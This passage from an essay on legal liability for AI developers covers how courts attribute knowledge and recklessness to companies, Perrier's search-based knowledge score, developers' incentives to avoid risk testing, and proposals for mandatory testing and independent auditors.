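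Treating every objection as proof of recklessness would be unfair, because a company with thousands of employees will have somebody on record against almost any release. After a disaster, the claimants' lawyers will find the one email that predicted it and ignore the nine that predicted something else. The best defence is a reply written at the time. If the chief executive had asked two other experts about the 1 in 100 figure and recorded why they disagreed, that record would show that she took the warning seriously. If she never answered the warning, the jury would probably assume that she didn't care.

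### How a company comes to know something

Now suppose the researcher never wrote to the chief executive. One team knows the model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, another knows a reliable way round the filter, and the chief executive has seen only the 1 in 500 estimate. Each team thinks its own finding is manageable. Nobody has combined the two findings, so nobody is aware of the real risk.

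*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways courts attribute wrongdoing to companies. One holds the company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. The other attributes the intentions of senior officers to the company. The *Model Penal Code* uses the second for most serious crimes, requiring that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. Neither approach helps much when each person knows only a harmless-looking part of the truth.

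A third approach adds together what different employees know, as in the 1987 bank case. It works reasonably well for showing which facts a company knew, but badly for showing conscious disregard. Together, the two teams' findings gave the company the information it needed to see the danger, but no employee both saw the danger and decided to ignore it. This looks like negligence, possibly gross negligence, in how the company shared information.

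Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes measuring what a company knows by how quickly and reliably its systems could find it out. If modern search tools can connect two reports in seconds, the company has a much weaker excuse for not connecting them than it would have had with paper files. Perrier's score for a particular fact is

score = 1 / (1 + t/T) × (1 − e)

where t is the time a search takes, T is a reference time that depends on the context, and e is the chance that the search gives a wrong answer. The company gets the score of its best available search, and it counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold.

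Suppose an AI search tool could connect the two teams' reports in one hour with a 10% chance of error, and the reference time is nine hours. The score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so the company counts as having known about the danger if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.85.

Perrier then connects the score to the traditional mental states. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable search, and constructive knowledge (the law's term for what it ought to have known) if it could have run one and didn't. It is reckless if it relies on a system that its own checks have shown to be unreliable. In one of Perrier's examples, a company puts self-driving cars on snowy roads after testing them only in sunshine, even though simulations of winter conditions show many errors.

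The proposal is useful for asking what a company should have known, and a court could apply that part without the formula. It is less convincing as a measure of recklessness, which requires that someone actually discovered the danger, because a high score shows only that someone could easily have done so. The result also depends on the reference time and the threshold, which a judge would have to choose with little guidance. Perrier demonstrates the formula with two imaginary firms and 62 invented documents, some of which hide wrongdoing behind phrases such as "market harmony". The demonstration doesn't show that courts would reach better decisions with the formula.

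### Learning not to look

The imagined company would have been safer in court if its researcher had never written the email. This is why Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. A company that investigates may create proof that its product caused harm and that it knew of the risk.

A rough calculation shows how strong the company's incentive not to test can be. Before the release, the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100, and a $2 million test would settle the question. If the test confirms the higher figure, the company buys the filter and society gains $41 million a year, which is the filter's $71 million benefit minus its $30 million cost. The test is therefore worth $8.2 million to society in expectation, about four times its cost. But if the company tests, it expects to spend $8 million, which is $2 million for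 the test plus a 20% chance of paying $30 million for the filter. If it doesn't test, it can keep saying that its best estimate was 1 in 500.

Companies in other industries face the same temptation, but regulators can often make them test their products. Ramakrishnan argues that no comparable rules apply to AI developers in the United States. He also thinks society relies unusually heavily on these developers to discover the dangers, because they have so much of the expertise.

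Strict liability only partly solves the problem. Evidence of what the company knew would matter less, though it could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence of causation would matter more. A company can log how people use a model if it sells access, but not if it publishes the weights. If the attacker had used a downloaded copy, the families might never have proved which model he used. Strict liability can therefore reward the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, the company at least risks a finding that publishing the weights was careless.

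The same pressure applies to what companies say in public. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect companies' lawyers to push hard for less candour, because the most honest warnings create the most evidence that a harm was foreseeable. They also give the opposing argument that a company can present its warnings as part of a serious effort to protect people. That argument would work for the chief executive who consulted two more experts, but not for one who issued public warnings and then skipped the test.

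Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. They rely partly on research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its exposure. But regulators inspect nuclear operators, so those companies have to investigate their risks anyway. The research is weaker evidence that an unregulated company would benefit from starting to investigate.

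The legal doctrine of wilful blindness covers some deliberate ignorance, such as that of a drug courier who avoids looking in the package. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who cancels a test because she is almost sure it will go badly meets both requirements. The company in the example probably doesn't, because it thought there was only a 20% chance that the risk was 1 in 100. Most tests a developer might avoid are also ones it doesn't expect to go badly, so the doctrine covers only the worst cases.

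Negligence law can fill some of the gap by treating the failure to test as careless in itself. A reasonable company would run a $2 million test with an expected value of $8.2 million. The families would still have to prove what the test would have found, which is difficult when the company prevented anyone from running it.

Ramakrishnan therefore considers several changes that only a legislature could make. It could add extra damages when a developer that wrongfully injured someone had not looked for the harm or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, it could make directors personally liable if the company had no such investigators. It could also penalise a developer for leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used, which would write Hand's point about the more careful captains into statute. In the imagined case, the developer would then face a penalty for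 leaving out the filter its competitor used, if that omission plausibly caused the deaths.

He doubts that even these would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging. Mandatory testing addresses the incentive problem most directly, because a company gains nothing by avoiding knowledge it must acquire anyway. The EU already requires tests of the most capable models. A company could still choose easy tests, so someone else needs to check the tests.

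Outside auditors could do this, but they need to be independent. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the main testing organisations, and that some of them probably still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on developers for access to models, so an evaluator who writes a damning report may not be invited back. Illinois will forbid its auditors to have a financial interest in the developer, which addresses the shareholding problem, but the developer will still choose and pay the auditor.
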